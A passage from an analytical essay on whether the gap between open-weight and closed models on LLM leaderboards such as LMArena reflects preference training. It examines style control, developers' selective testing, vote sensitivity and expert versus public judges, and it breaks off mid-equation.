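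Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. Most of that difference probably has other causes, such as positive answers being longer or coming from better models. When the fit also included the models, length and formatting, the coefficients for tone ranged only from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emoji was close to zero (−0.004). However, very negative answers beat negative ones in 65% of votes. The researchers suspect that some users had asked to be insulted, with prompts like "Roast me", and liked models that complied.

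Adjusting for tone as well as style moved Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick Experimental down and Claude 3.7 up. Grok 3 was a closed model and Llama 4 Maverick Experimental was a special version of an open-weight one, so a warm tone does not obviously favour open-weight or closed models.

The researchers planned to extend sentiment control to every category of the ranking. But the votes LMArena released that summer included only Markdown and token counts for style control, and Arena's changelog has no mention of tone. So warmth probably still counts towards chat ratings, even when it turns into flattery.

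### The gap with and without the adjustment

If closed models owed their lead to presentation, style control should move open-weight models up. It has sometimes done so, and sometimes the opposite.

| Date and ranking | Best open-weight model | Rank without adjustment | Rank with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, Arena, all prompts | Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 |
| August 2024, Arena, hard prompts | Llama 3.1 405B | 4 | 3 |
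| June 2025, Arena, all prompts | a DeepSeek model | 3 | 6 |
| September 2025, SEAL Showdown | Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 12 |

LMSYS's 2024 post lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that "rise substantially", but in the post's own figures the model keeps the same rank on the full set of prompts and gains one place on hard ones. Of two other open-weight models, Mistral Large rose from sixteenth to thirteenth on the full set, while Athene 70B fell from sixteenth to seventeenth.

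Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automated copy of Arena's data, has the newest figures that show rankings both with and without style control, from 25 June 2025. Without style control, the best open-weight model, from DeepSeek, shared third place, 53 points behind a Google model. With style control, it fell to sixth. The two OpenAI models that had shared third place with it stayed third or rose to second, while a closed xAI model fell further than DeepSeek's, to seventh. DeepSeek's model had therefore benefited from its presentation, and adjusting for style put more closed models clearly ahead of it.

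Llama 4 Maverick, the only open-weight model in Scale AI's ranking, was still 113 points behind the leader after adjustments for length, formatting and loading time, so those factors do not explain that gap.

The four rank comparisons give no sign that closed models as a group win votes through longer or better formatted answers, though four is a small number and ranks are a crude measure. Style seems to vary more between developers and between individual models than between open-weight and closed models. Whether style favours closed models matters less for the current gap, because Arena has already removed its estimated effect.

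### The left-hand answer and the earlier turns

Besides style, Arena corrects for two biases it found in votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons between two models. Voters favoured the left-hand answer, and they favoured models from the organisation whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Since March 2026, Arena has converted 10% of ordinary chats this way, drawing both models at random. It applies the corrections in its text, vision, search and document rankings, but its announcement doesn't give the size of either effect.

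If Arena assigns the sides at random, the left-hand bias helps every model equally often and mainly adds noise. The second bias could distort the comparison between open-weight and closed models because it favors companies whose models people already use. Scale AI also includes a term for the model already in the conversation. On its platform, users talked to OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 far more than to any other model. If Arena's users have similar habits, the uncorrected votes would have given closed models a small extra advantage.

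In 2025, LMArena found that Google's Gemini models won less often in the second and later rounds of a conversation, when both models received the previous winner's answer as context. The decline was smaller when that answer came from another Gemini model. Voters don't see the models' names, so brand loyalty can't be the whole explanation. They may prefer an answer that continues in the same manner as the previous ones, and the models may also do better work when they continue from text like their own. Even if the advantage of following a related model is real, it depends on the earlier conversation, so it doesn't belong in a general rating.

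### Should style count?

The main objection to style control is that a clear layout is part of a good answer. Numbered steps make instructions easier to follow, and a longer answer may contain the explanation the user needed. The abilities that make a model good may also help it fit the format to the reader's task, so style control could take away credit the model deserves. LMSYS accepts that this can happen, for example on reasoning questions, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Its analysis of votes was only observational, and it hoped to run randomised trials that varied length and formatting.

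Adjusting for a bias can remove real quality too, as Scale AI's adjustment for loading time probably did. The company's users tended to prefer answers that took longer to arrive, possibly because they associated the wait with careful work. But models that reason before they answer also take longer, and in Scale AI's data this reasoning helped on difficult prompts. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. The loss of real quality was likely small, because most of the prompts were easy.

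Even if good models tend to write longer answers, that alone should not distort the length coefficient much, because the fit gives each model its own rating. The coefficient comes mainly from repeated comparisons between the same models, in which sometimes one and sometimes the other writes the longer answer. It could still be distorted if a model's longer answers are also its better ones. Finding out would take an experiment in which voters see the same content at different lengths or in different layouts, rather than more votes of the same kind.

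Liu (2026) concludes in *chatbot arena analysis* that the top of the Arena ranking has become a "beauty pageant". The analysis tried to separate style from quality using 140,000 votes. Eleven features, mostly of length, formatting and tone, predicted the winner with a score of 0.656, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Liu compared only models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, knowing which models were competing barely helped predict the winner (0.53), but style still helped a little (0.585).

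A score of 0.585 is not much better than guessing, and across all votes the style features accounted for only about 4% of the variation in outcomes. Even when two models have the same win rate, one may write a better answer to a given prompt, and that answer may also be better formatted. Word count lost about three quarters of its weight in the close contests, which suggests that much of its apparent effect in the full data came from strong models writing more. Liu's fit, unlike Arena's, does not give each model its own rating.

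The better argument for style control is that judges can prefer a well-presented answer to a more accurate one. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave human and model judges deliberately flawed answers, and the judges penalized factual errors less than excessive brevity or bad grammar. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in the language models then used as judges. The models' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following, and they prioritized style over factual accuracy. Developers were using such judgements to show that new methods of preference training worked, so a method could appear to improve alignment when it mainly taught models to write in a way that the judge liked. These results are about earlier judges, and newer ones may do better.

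Style is also much easier to change than knowledge. Someone who finds an open-weight model too terse can ask for more detail, or for headings, but can't instruct it to know more. Sometimes bad formatting isn't even a choice. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text through its programming interface, and adjusting for Markdown alone raised it from ninth place to fifth in Scale AI's ranking. (With the adjustments for length and loading time added, it was ninth again.)

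Which ranking is better depends on what it is for. The unadjusted ranking is more useful to a company choosing a chatbot for customers who will see its answers in their default length and format. Someone who can set the length and format, or who mostly cares about content, is better served by the adjusted ranking, though the adjustment may also remove some differences in quality.

Neither version isolates preference alignment. Among other things, preference training teaches a model how long its answers should be and how to format them, because the people who compare answers respond to both. Style control removes this effect as a distortion. The 39-point chat gap therefore leaves out one of the most direct effects preference training can have on votes, and would largely exclude any difference in how well the two developers taught their models to present an answer.

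## Unequal testing conditions for open and closed models

A developer that tests ten versions of a model on Arena and publishes only the best score gains an advantage that style control does not remove. A model may also benefit from being shown to voters more often, or from running on a well-configured server while its rival runs on a badly configured one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's practices favoured a handful of large companies, most of them developers of closed models.

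### Private tests before release

The study audited 243 public models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, using records of about two million battles (Arena's term for its comparisons). Arena's public data leaves out unreleased models. To find them, the researchers ran a script that opened about 150 battles a day from January to March 2025, asked both models who they were and then voted for a tie. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so this should not have affected the ranking.

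The script found 27 unreleased models from Meta shortly before the launch of Llama 4, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. It found none from academic laboratories. A smaller check of the ranking for image questions found another 16 from Meta. The counts depend on the models' own answers about their identity, which can be wrong. For example, some of LMArena's experimental models gave their name as ChatGPT.

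Private testing also benefited developers of open-weight models, since Meta, its heaviest user, was then a leading developer of them. But a company that hosts a closed model can replace it at any time, which gives it more opportunities to test. In November 2024, Google took first place on the leaderboard on the 14th, OpenAI on the 20th, and Google again on the 21st with a different version. Singh and colleagues think a company could hardly take first place twice in a week without testing several variants at once.

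Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Cohere's open-weight Aya Expanse appeared in fewer battles than closed models. They disclose this, and it is a reason to be more careful with their interpretations than with their counts.

### Who got the battles

Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The study counts fully open-source models separately. The number of closed models and the averages in the table are calculated from the study's other figures.

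| Type of model | Models | Share of data | Average share per model | Retired or inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% | 80% |
| Open weights only | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% | 87.8% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% | 89% |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that open models had 40.9% of the battles, not 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because the lower one left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. With those included, the study's shares add up to 38.6%. The average closed model still received about 1.7 times as much data as the average model with downloadable weights.

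One cause was the sampling rate, the percentage of a day's battles in which a model takes part. The highest daily rate for any Google or OpenAI model was 34%, compared with 13% for DeepSeek and 3% for the research institute AI2. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because users prefer that. Most of the best models were closed, so this rule gives closed models more battles even when it is applied evenly.

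The other cause was the removal of models from Arena. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had cut the sampling rate of 205 models to almost zero, although its official list of retired models included only 47.

Having fewer votes widens a model's confidence interval but does not lower its rating. Removing a model can do more harm because the prompts change over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%, and the rating of a model removed early does not reflect this shift. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of the others. The study also shows that ratings become unreliable when too few pairs of models have been compared, though it does not show that Arena's actual comparisons had become that sparse. Neither problem should matter much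 for two recent models that voters still compare on the same prompts.

### Training on Arena's prompts

Extra battles benefit a developer more directly by giving it more prompts. In 2025, a developer that served its own model saw every prompt the model received on Arena. If another company hosted the model, the developer could ask for 20% of the data. Old prompts are useful because users send some of them again. In January 2025, users repeated 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts word for word.

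To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter base model. Each version received the same amount of training, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. The study's most quoted number, 112%, is the relative increase from the first figure to the last. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the scores changed little (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

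Under Arena's formula, a rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal about 200 points, five times the present gap in chat. But LMArena pointed out that no people voted in this experiment. GPT-4o was the judge, and it may have rewarded a style of answering that the model learned from the Arena examples. Judge models of that period tended to put style first. The starting win rate was also low. Large companies already train on their own chat data, including private user feedback, so they would probably gain much less from adding Arena's.

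Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had overfitted to the peculiarities of one test. That is possible, but the model may instead have become better at answering everyday requests, which multiple-choice questions would not measure. The experiment makes it plausible that access to Arena's prompts helps on Arena, but it doesn't show how many points that access added to any model's rating.

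### Publishing the best of ten

Suppose that a developer tests ten variants that are all equally good, and that each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, which takes roughly 1,200 decisive votes against similar opponents. Some variants will happen to meet generous voters. If the errors follow a normal distribution, with F(x) the chance that one error is below x, then the chance that all ten are below x is F(x)¹⁰. On average the largest error is

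∫ (F(x) − F(x)¹⁰) dx ≈ 1.54 standard errors.

The published variant will therefore look about 15 points better than it is, although the developer has done nothing except choose.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess, standard error 10 | Expected excess, standard error 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

Fifteen points is about two fifths of the 39-point lead that the highest-rated closed model has over Kimi K3 in chat. Without them, the lead would be 24 points, and the closed model's expected share of the votes would be 53% instead of 56%. The effect is probably smaller, because the closed model's interval of 10 points either way implies a standard error of about 5. With that error, choosing the best-scoring of ten equally good variants would add 8 points, and choosing from 27 would add 10. Even these estimates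 assume that all the closed model's votes came in before its developer chose a variant, and that Moonshot tested only one version of Kimi K3. The number of variants each company tested is not public. Selection of this kind could explain part of the chat gap but very little of the 139-point gap in web development.

LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. That fits the last row of the table, since 3,000 votes, about a third of them ties, give a standard error of about 5 points. The gain then fades as new votes arrive, because the luck that raised the variant's early score doesn't carry over to them.

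Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains in a simulation, about 100 points for ten variants in their summary and about 50 points for twenty in the body of the paper. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in LMArena's defence, objected that the original simulation did not separate luck from real differences in quality, and that a benchmark ought to help a developer find the better variant. Suppose the true ratings of ten variants and their measurement errors both have a standard deviation of 10 points. The winner will then look about 22 points better than the average variant, and half of that lead will remain after new votes because it reflects a real difference in quality.

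The study's tests on Arena fit this account. Cohere submitted the same small vision model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly noted that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be noise. That is consistent with the study, because a developer who may keep the higher score benefits from such noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Noise alone would seldom produce a difference that large, so voters probably did prefer one version.

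LMArena defended this kind of selection in a statement reported by The Decoder, saying that if testing helps developers to fit models to millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". But a developer who tests widely finds its best variant, while one who tests less has to guess. Part of a gap between open-weight and closed models could then reflect how much each developer tested, even though voters sincerely prefer the winner.

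### What Arena changed

In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The rule Arena introduced in September 2025 is broader but vaguer. Under it, Arena labels the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until "enough" fresh votes arrive. Arena also now publishes a list of retired models and limits how often a very common prompt can count.

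Arena did not adopt the study's two main proposals, which were to publish every variant's score and to limit the number of variants, for instance to three at a time. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Arena states there that its ratings remain unbiased however often it samples each model. Its weighting of votes can correct for how often two models are compared, but not for scores that a developer chose to withhold.

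Outsiders may also find the ranking harder to check than Arena once intended. In mid-2025, LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to release all the votes behind the public ranking. Arena's current policy describes releasing a fraction of its data.

### How few votes can change the top ranks

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that deleting two votes would change the leader in older Arena data, and they tried the same test on other rankings. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the difference between two models, deletes the most influential votes and recalculates all the ratings to confirm each reversal they report.

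| Ranking | Votes or games to delete | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, chat | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Arena, images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, which Huang and colleagues suggest makes its ranking more robust. It also compared only six models, so a near tie at the top was less likely. The basketball result shows that the problem isn't limited to amateur voters. A 2026 talk on the same work, also called *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, added that the sensitivity does not disappear as data accumulates.

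Deliberately changing the top ranks takes more votes, but a few hundred planted among 1.7 million can be enough, according to earlier work that Huang and colleagues summarise. Replacing a tenth of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Arena has filtered out users with statistically unusual voting patterns since September 2025.

None of this favours closed or open-weight models in particular, and a 39-point gap is hard to overturn. In the hypothetical contest that A won by 556 votes to 444, someone would have to delete 113 of A's wins, 11% of all votes, to put B ahead.

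### The same model on different terms

Voters judge a model as it is served, and the settings can matter as much as the parameters. The most visible setting is how much the model reasons before it answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 both appear in Arena's web ranking at "max", but an open-weight model run at a lower setting than its closed rival would look worse than it is. Closed models also tend to come in more versions. *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, covers five configurations of each. Because ratings are noisy, having more versions gives closed models more chances at a high rating by luck, so comparing only the highest-rated entries widens the gap slightly.

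A system prompt is an instruction that the model receives before the user's message, and voters do not see it. Arena's April 2026 policy let developers choose one for their public models. The current version no longer mentions this, so it is unclear whether they still can. A prompt written to please voters would help both open and closed models. But people who download an open-weight model get only the parameters, not the system prompt, and may find the model less appealing than they would expect from its rating. Similarly, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that did well on Arena differed from the one Meta released.

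Open-weight models face a risk of their own, because any company can host them. A host may use the wrong settings, or store the parameters with fewer digits to save memory and run faster. Either can make answers worse, which would widen the measured gap without any difference in training. Arena takes the host into account. It has listed an image model separately when the model ran on an outside platform, and in August 2026 it replaced scores from such a platform with scores from the developer's own service. It also labels one of Nvidia's open-weight models as NVFP4, a format with only four bits per number. If the developer recommends that format, the result is a fair test of the product. Arena doesn't state the precision of most entries, and outsiders can't check it for closed models.

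Some closed products use more than one model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed questions on certain topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis (2026) included the fallback answers in Fable 5's overall score, and Mozilla notes that its comparison of open and closed models also includes fallback answers in the results for Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

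The effect depends heavily on the subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, reports that the older model handled about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Fable 5 scored 93% with the fallback. When the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. Its average over all of Vals AI's main tests barely changed.

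In chat votes, a closed model keeps most of its lead if an older model answers the prompts its safeguards catch. Suppose a closed model leads an open-weight rival by 39 rating points and its safeguards catch one prompt in twenty. If it refused those prompts and lost every vote on them, its lead would shrink to about 20 points. If an older model answered them instead and won half of those votes, the lead would be about 37 points.

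## Who judges, and what they can check

In votes up to January 2026, researchers judging answers about scientific papers placed the best closed model 110 points above the best open-weight one. A panel of the American and British public placed an open-weight model second out of 28. These results are consistent with the idea that the gap grows with the judge's expertise because specialists notice mistakes that other voters miss, but there is too little data to tell. The two groups judged mostly different models on different tasks, and the few pairs of models that both kinds of judge have compared show no consistent pattern.

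*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the public panel, called HUMAINE. The researchers voted on the platform introduced in *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The table also includes OpenAI's test of professional work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), and a later version without human graders, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*.

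| Test | Judges | Agreement between judges | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE | 23,404 members of the public | – | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1st | DeepSeek V3-0324, 2nd |
| SciArena | Researchers | 82% | o3, 1,151 | DeepSeek-R1-0528, 1,042 (10th) |
| GDPval | Professionals in the same occupation | 71% | Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6% wins or ties against a human | None tested |
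| GDPval-AA v2.1 | A panel of models | – | Claude Opus 5.5, 1,866 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 1,856 (3rd) |

### A panel balanced by age and politics

Petrova and her colleagues work for Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or called a tie on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and overall. Most people wanted information (71.5%), and the most common subject was health (12.9%).

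Arena counts a tie as half a win, but HUMAINE gives ties a probability of their own:

P(A wins) : P(tie) : P(B wins) = e^η : ν : e^(−η).

Here η is model A's advantage for a voter of a given age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and ν is how readily people call a tie on that question. The final ranking weights the groups by their share of the census population.

Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek V3-0324 was second, clearly ahead of a group of closed models that included Mistral's Magistral Medium and xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 3. DeepSeek was only fifth on task performance. Its rank on communication style is uncertain because the paper's results put Gemini first on every question, but its discussion puts DeepSeek first on style.

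Many of these votes had little to do with the quality of the work. Participants in the youngest age group called a tie on task performance in 32% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only about 10%. In the oldest group, the figures were 39% and about 13%. So in at least a fifth of comparisons, people chose an overall winner between two models whose work they had called equal. On trust and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely bring up anything that would let people compare models on this.

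Age divided participants more than politics or ethnicity did. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium was first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those over 54, while Gemini did better with older people. A website with mostly young visitors could therefore rank models differently from a balanced panel. Magistral Medium and Gemini are both closed, so their results don't suggest that either age group favours open-weight models.

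Rankings for single groups can rest on few votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which reuses the HUMAINE data for 15 models, had 14,266 votes from the largest ethnic group and 1,392 from the smallest. The data also can't show how often two participants would agree, because everyone chose their own topic and no two judged the same answers. Ordinary Arena votes have the same limitation.

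### Researchers who check citations

On SciArena, a user asks a research question and the platform finds up to 30 relevant passages from scientific papers. Two models then write answers from the same passages, with citations. The platform removes headings, bold text and lists, so formatting should matter less than on Arena.

The first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. When a second researcher from a closely related field judged the same pair of answers, the two agreed 82% of the time. Agreement was highest in healthcare (87%) and lowest in the humanities and social sciences (78%). Researchers who judged the same pair again after two weeks or more gave the same verdict 94% of the time. The platform later opened to the public, and three of the paper's authors checked a sample of the public votes. Of the 133 votes they felt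 able to judge, they considered 9% wrong and 17% debatable.

These voters paid attention to whether a citation supported the claim next to it. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much this affected votes in the same way that style control estimates the effect of length. They compared their results with those from Search Arena, where general users vote on answers from models with web search.

| Feature of the answer | Effect on researchers' votes | Effect on general users' votes |
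|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.155 | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant citations | −0.154 | 0.27 |
| Length | 0.141 | 0.33 |

General users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, while researchers penalised irrelevant citations and those that contradicted the claim. The exact numbers are not comparable, because a language model sorted the SciArena citations into these groups and the two platforms differ in more than their voters. But the difference between reward and penalty is the clearest evidence in these studies that people who can check an answer reward different things from people who can't.

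OpenAI's o3 led the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, by 110 points, which corresponds to winning about 65% of votes. Given the number of votes on each model, that lead is uncertain by roughly 28 points either way. Both models date from spring 2025, so age doesn't explain the gap. But o3 also led two other closed models, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 90 points and Grok 4 by 107, so the gap mostly reflects how much researchers liked o3 in particular. In a sample of 200 votes, Zhao and colleagues found that o3 explained the cited papers in more detail, used more precise terms, covered more ground and organised its answers better.

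The result also varies by field. The best closed model led the best open-weight one by 118 points in engineering but by only 69 in both natural science and healthcare. Some of that variation is noise, because each field has so few votes.

### Professionals and finished work

GDPval's judges had the most opportunity to check what they were comparing. OpenAI recruited people from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, to write tasks from their own work. For 220 of these tasks, professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without labels. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model produced three versions of every task, and three people graded each version, for a total of 1,980 gradings per model.

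OpenAI had seven models graded this way: four of its own, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, along with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. None is open-weight, so the most careful human comparison of professional work provides no evidence about the gap. Later results don't provide any either. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* reports that the top model now wins or ties about 74% of the time, but its text doesn't name the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, all closed.

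GDPval shows that presentation still influences specialists. Claude Opus 4.1 came first largely because of its layouts and slides, while GPT-5 was more accurate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude won 48% of comparisons on slides but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. A prompt telling it to check its files removed them, reduced other formatting errors and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Preferring clean formatting isn't necessarily a bias in paid work, since a client would also object to black squares.

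Professionals often disagreed. OpenAI scores each verdict as 0 for a loss, ½ for a tie and 1 for a win, and defines the agreement between two judges as

1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

averaged over all pairs of verdicts on the same piece of work. The result was 71%. Two judges who tossed coins and never called a tie would reach 50%. SciArena calculates agreement differently, so its 82% doesn't show that researchers are more reliable than other professionals. OpenAI also asked new experts to look at work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was the better of the two.

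### Model judges in place of experts

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less than they agreed with each other. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the grader's agreement above chance was about three quarters of the experts'. It also did worse when grading strong OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own answers. In the 2026 conference version, Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not consider the grader a full substitute.

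The shortfall was larger on scientific questions. The best judge model Zhao and colleagues tested, o3, picked the researchers' preferred answer 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. At least for judges of that generation, specialist work therefore seems to be an exception to earlier findings that model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other.

Artificial Analysis has gone furthest in replacing the experts. It runs current models on GDPval's 220 public tasks, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* attributes the verdicts to a "judge panel". The panel almost certainly consists of language models, since the company's similar test of office work, AA-Briefcase, uses Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash as judges.

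In late November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 10 points behind the leader on this test, well within the margin of error. It was 26 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, which leads it by 139 points in Arena's web development ranking. It was also 123 points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, the top model in chat. Any bias among the judges towards their own companies' models would probably hurt Kimi, so it is unlikely to explain this result. But nobody has published a comparison of this panel's judgements with those of professionals on these models. The result shows that Kimi K3.1 Pro can produce office work that other models rate highly, but not that experts prefer it.

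Agreement among model judges doesn't show that they are right either, because models trained on similar data may share the same mistakes. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which also scores GDPval tasks with a model, found that three small judge models agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time.

### Expert prompts on Arena

Arena's Expert category selects prompts rather than judges, so it doesn't directly test expert judgement. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes the category as the hardest prompts from expert users, and Arena's help page describes it as prompts from "expert contributors". A difficult question is some evidence that its author knows the field, though students ask difficult questions too. Even an expert may ask a question because they don't know the answer.

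LMArena compared expert and general prompts for 139 models in December 2025 and concluded that the expert ranking separates the best models well. It grouped models by whether they reason before answering, not by whether their weights are open. In LMArena's older category of hard prompts, the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B ranked slightly higher in August 2024 than it did on all prompts. This is weak evidence, from one model, against the gap between open and closed models growing with difficulty.

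### Errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023) had models write answers that varied in confidence and complexity, and asked people to mark the errors. Raters missed more factual errors when the wording was confident, and they also preferred the confident answers. Their overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and contradictions.

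The models in that experiment are long obsolete. Current ones make fewer of the simple mistakes that a careful reader could catch, but their remaining errors may be harder to see. Later work suggests that the underlying problem persists. Petrova and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Li and others in which people, compared with advanced language models, were less sensitive to errors and cared more about whether an answer supported their own position. Search Arena provides a more concrete example, as its users rewarded irrelevant citations even though they could have opened the links.

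None of these studies measures how often today's voters choose a wrong answer over a correct one when they can't verify either. SciArena's figure of 9% wrong votes comes closest, but it is based on the authors' own judgement of 133 votes on a specialist platform. The rate among Arena's general voters could be much higher on technical questions, and close to zero on requests for a birthday poem, where there is little to verify.

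### Does the gap grow with expertise?

Random mistakes by voters would make any gap look smaller. Suppose specialists prefer a closed model's answers 65% of the time, a lead of nearly 110 points. If half of general voters can't tell the answers apart and pick at random, while the rest vote as specialists do, the closed model's share among general voters falls to 57.5% and its lead to just over 50 points, even though the models are the same. Random votes would shrink the gaps between closed models too, so a larger gap among specialists wouldn't by itself show a weakness particular to open-weight models.

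Voters who can't check an answer may go by confident wording or the number of citations rather than pick at random. This favors whichever model writes more confidently or cites more sources, which could widen the gap between open-weight and closed models or reverse it.

The best available test is to compare how different judges rate the same models. SciArena shares a few models with HUMAINE, and probably with the Arena ranking of June 2025.

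| Closed and open-weight model | General voters | Researchers on SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Closed ahead by 53 points (Arena) | Closed ahead by 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3-0324 | Closed ahead (HUMAINE) | Closed ahead by 58 |
| Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3-0324 | Open-weight ahead (HUMAINE) | Closed ahead by 41 |
| Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3-0324 | Open-weight ahead (HUMAINE) | Open-weight ahead by 14 |

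The Arena figure comes from Cherry AI's copy of the ranking without style control. That copy names only the companies, but the figure is probably for these two models. If so, the first pair contradicts the hypothesis, since the gap was smaller among researchers. The Grok 4 pair supports it, because the public preferred DeepSeek and the researchers preferred Grok. The other two pairs are in the same order in both rankings, and HUMAINE's published ranks don't show whether the gap changed. The SciArena differences are uncertain by roughly 25 to 35 points, so only the 58-point and 41-point leads are clearly larger than noise.

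Even the reversal for Grok 4 may have little to do with expertise. HUMAINE's participants mostly asked everyday questions, while SciArena's voters wanted summaries of research papers. A model can be better at one than the other whoever is judging. Separating the effect of expertise from the effect of the task would require showing the same pairs of answers to specialists and to the general public.

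A platform that knows its voters' occupations could help show whether lawyers, for example, judge legal answers differently from everyone else. Scale Labs sorted 108,176 prompts from its Showdown comparisons by profession, using the job titles on users' résumés. But Showdown ranked only one open-weight model in September 2025, so unless it has added more since, its data would reveal little about open-weight models.

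## Separating capability from preference alignment

Voters may choose a closed model simply because it can do more, in which case its lead reveals nothing about preference training. As a simplification, suppose that a model's chat rating is a sum of five terms:

rating = a × capability + b × preference training + presentation + testing conditions + error.

Here *a* is the number of rating points added by each unit of capability, and *b* is the number added by each unit of preference training. Gemini 4 Carbon's 39-point lead over Kimi K3 combines their differences in every term. Closed and open-weight models tend to differ in all of these terms, so we can't calculate *b* from the raw gap alone.

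Outsiders can estimate some of the factors behind the gap between open-weight and closed models. Style control already removes the estimated effect of length and formatting, publishing only the best of several tested versions might account for 8 to 10 points, and benchmarks measure capability. But outsiders can't measure preference training, because it has no agreed unit and relies on data they rarely see. The obvious approach is to subtract the part of the gap that capability explains and examine what remains.

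The remainder probably understates preference training, because a company that can afford to improve capability can usually afford both. Let C be capability and P preference training, and suppose that P = d·C + u, where u is the part of preference training that doesn't rise with capability. Then

a·C + b·P = (a + b·d)·C + b·u.

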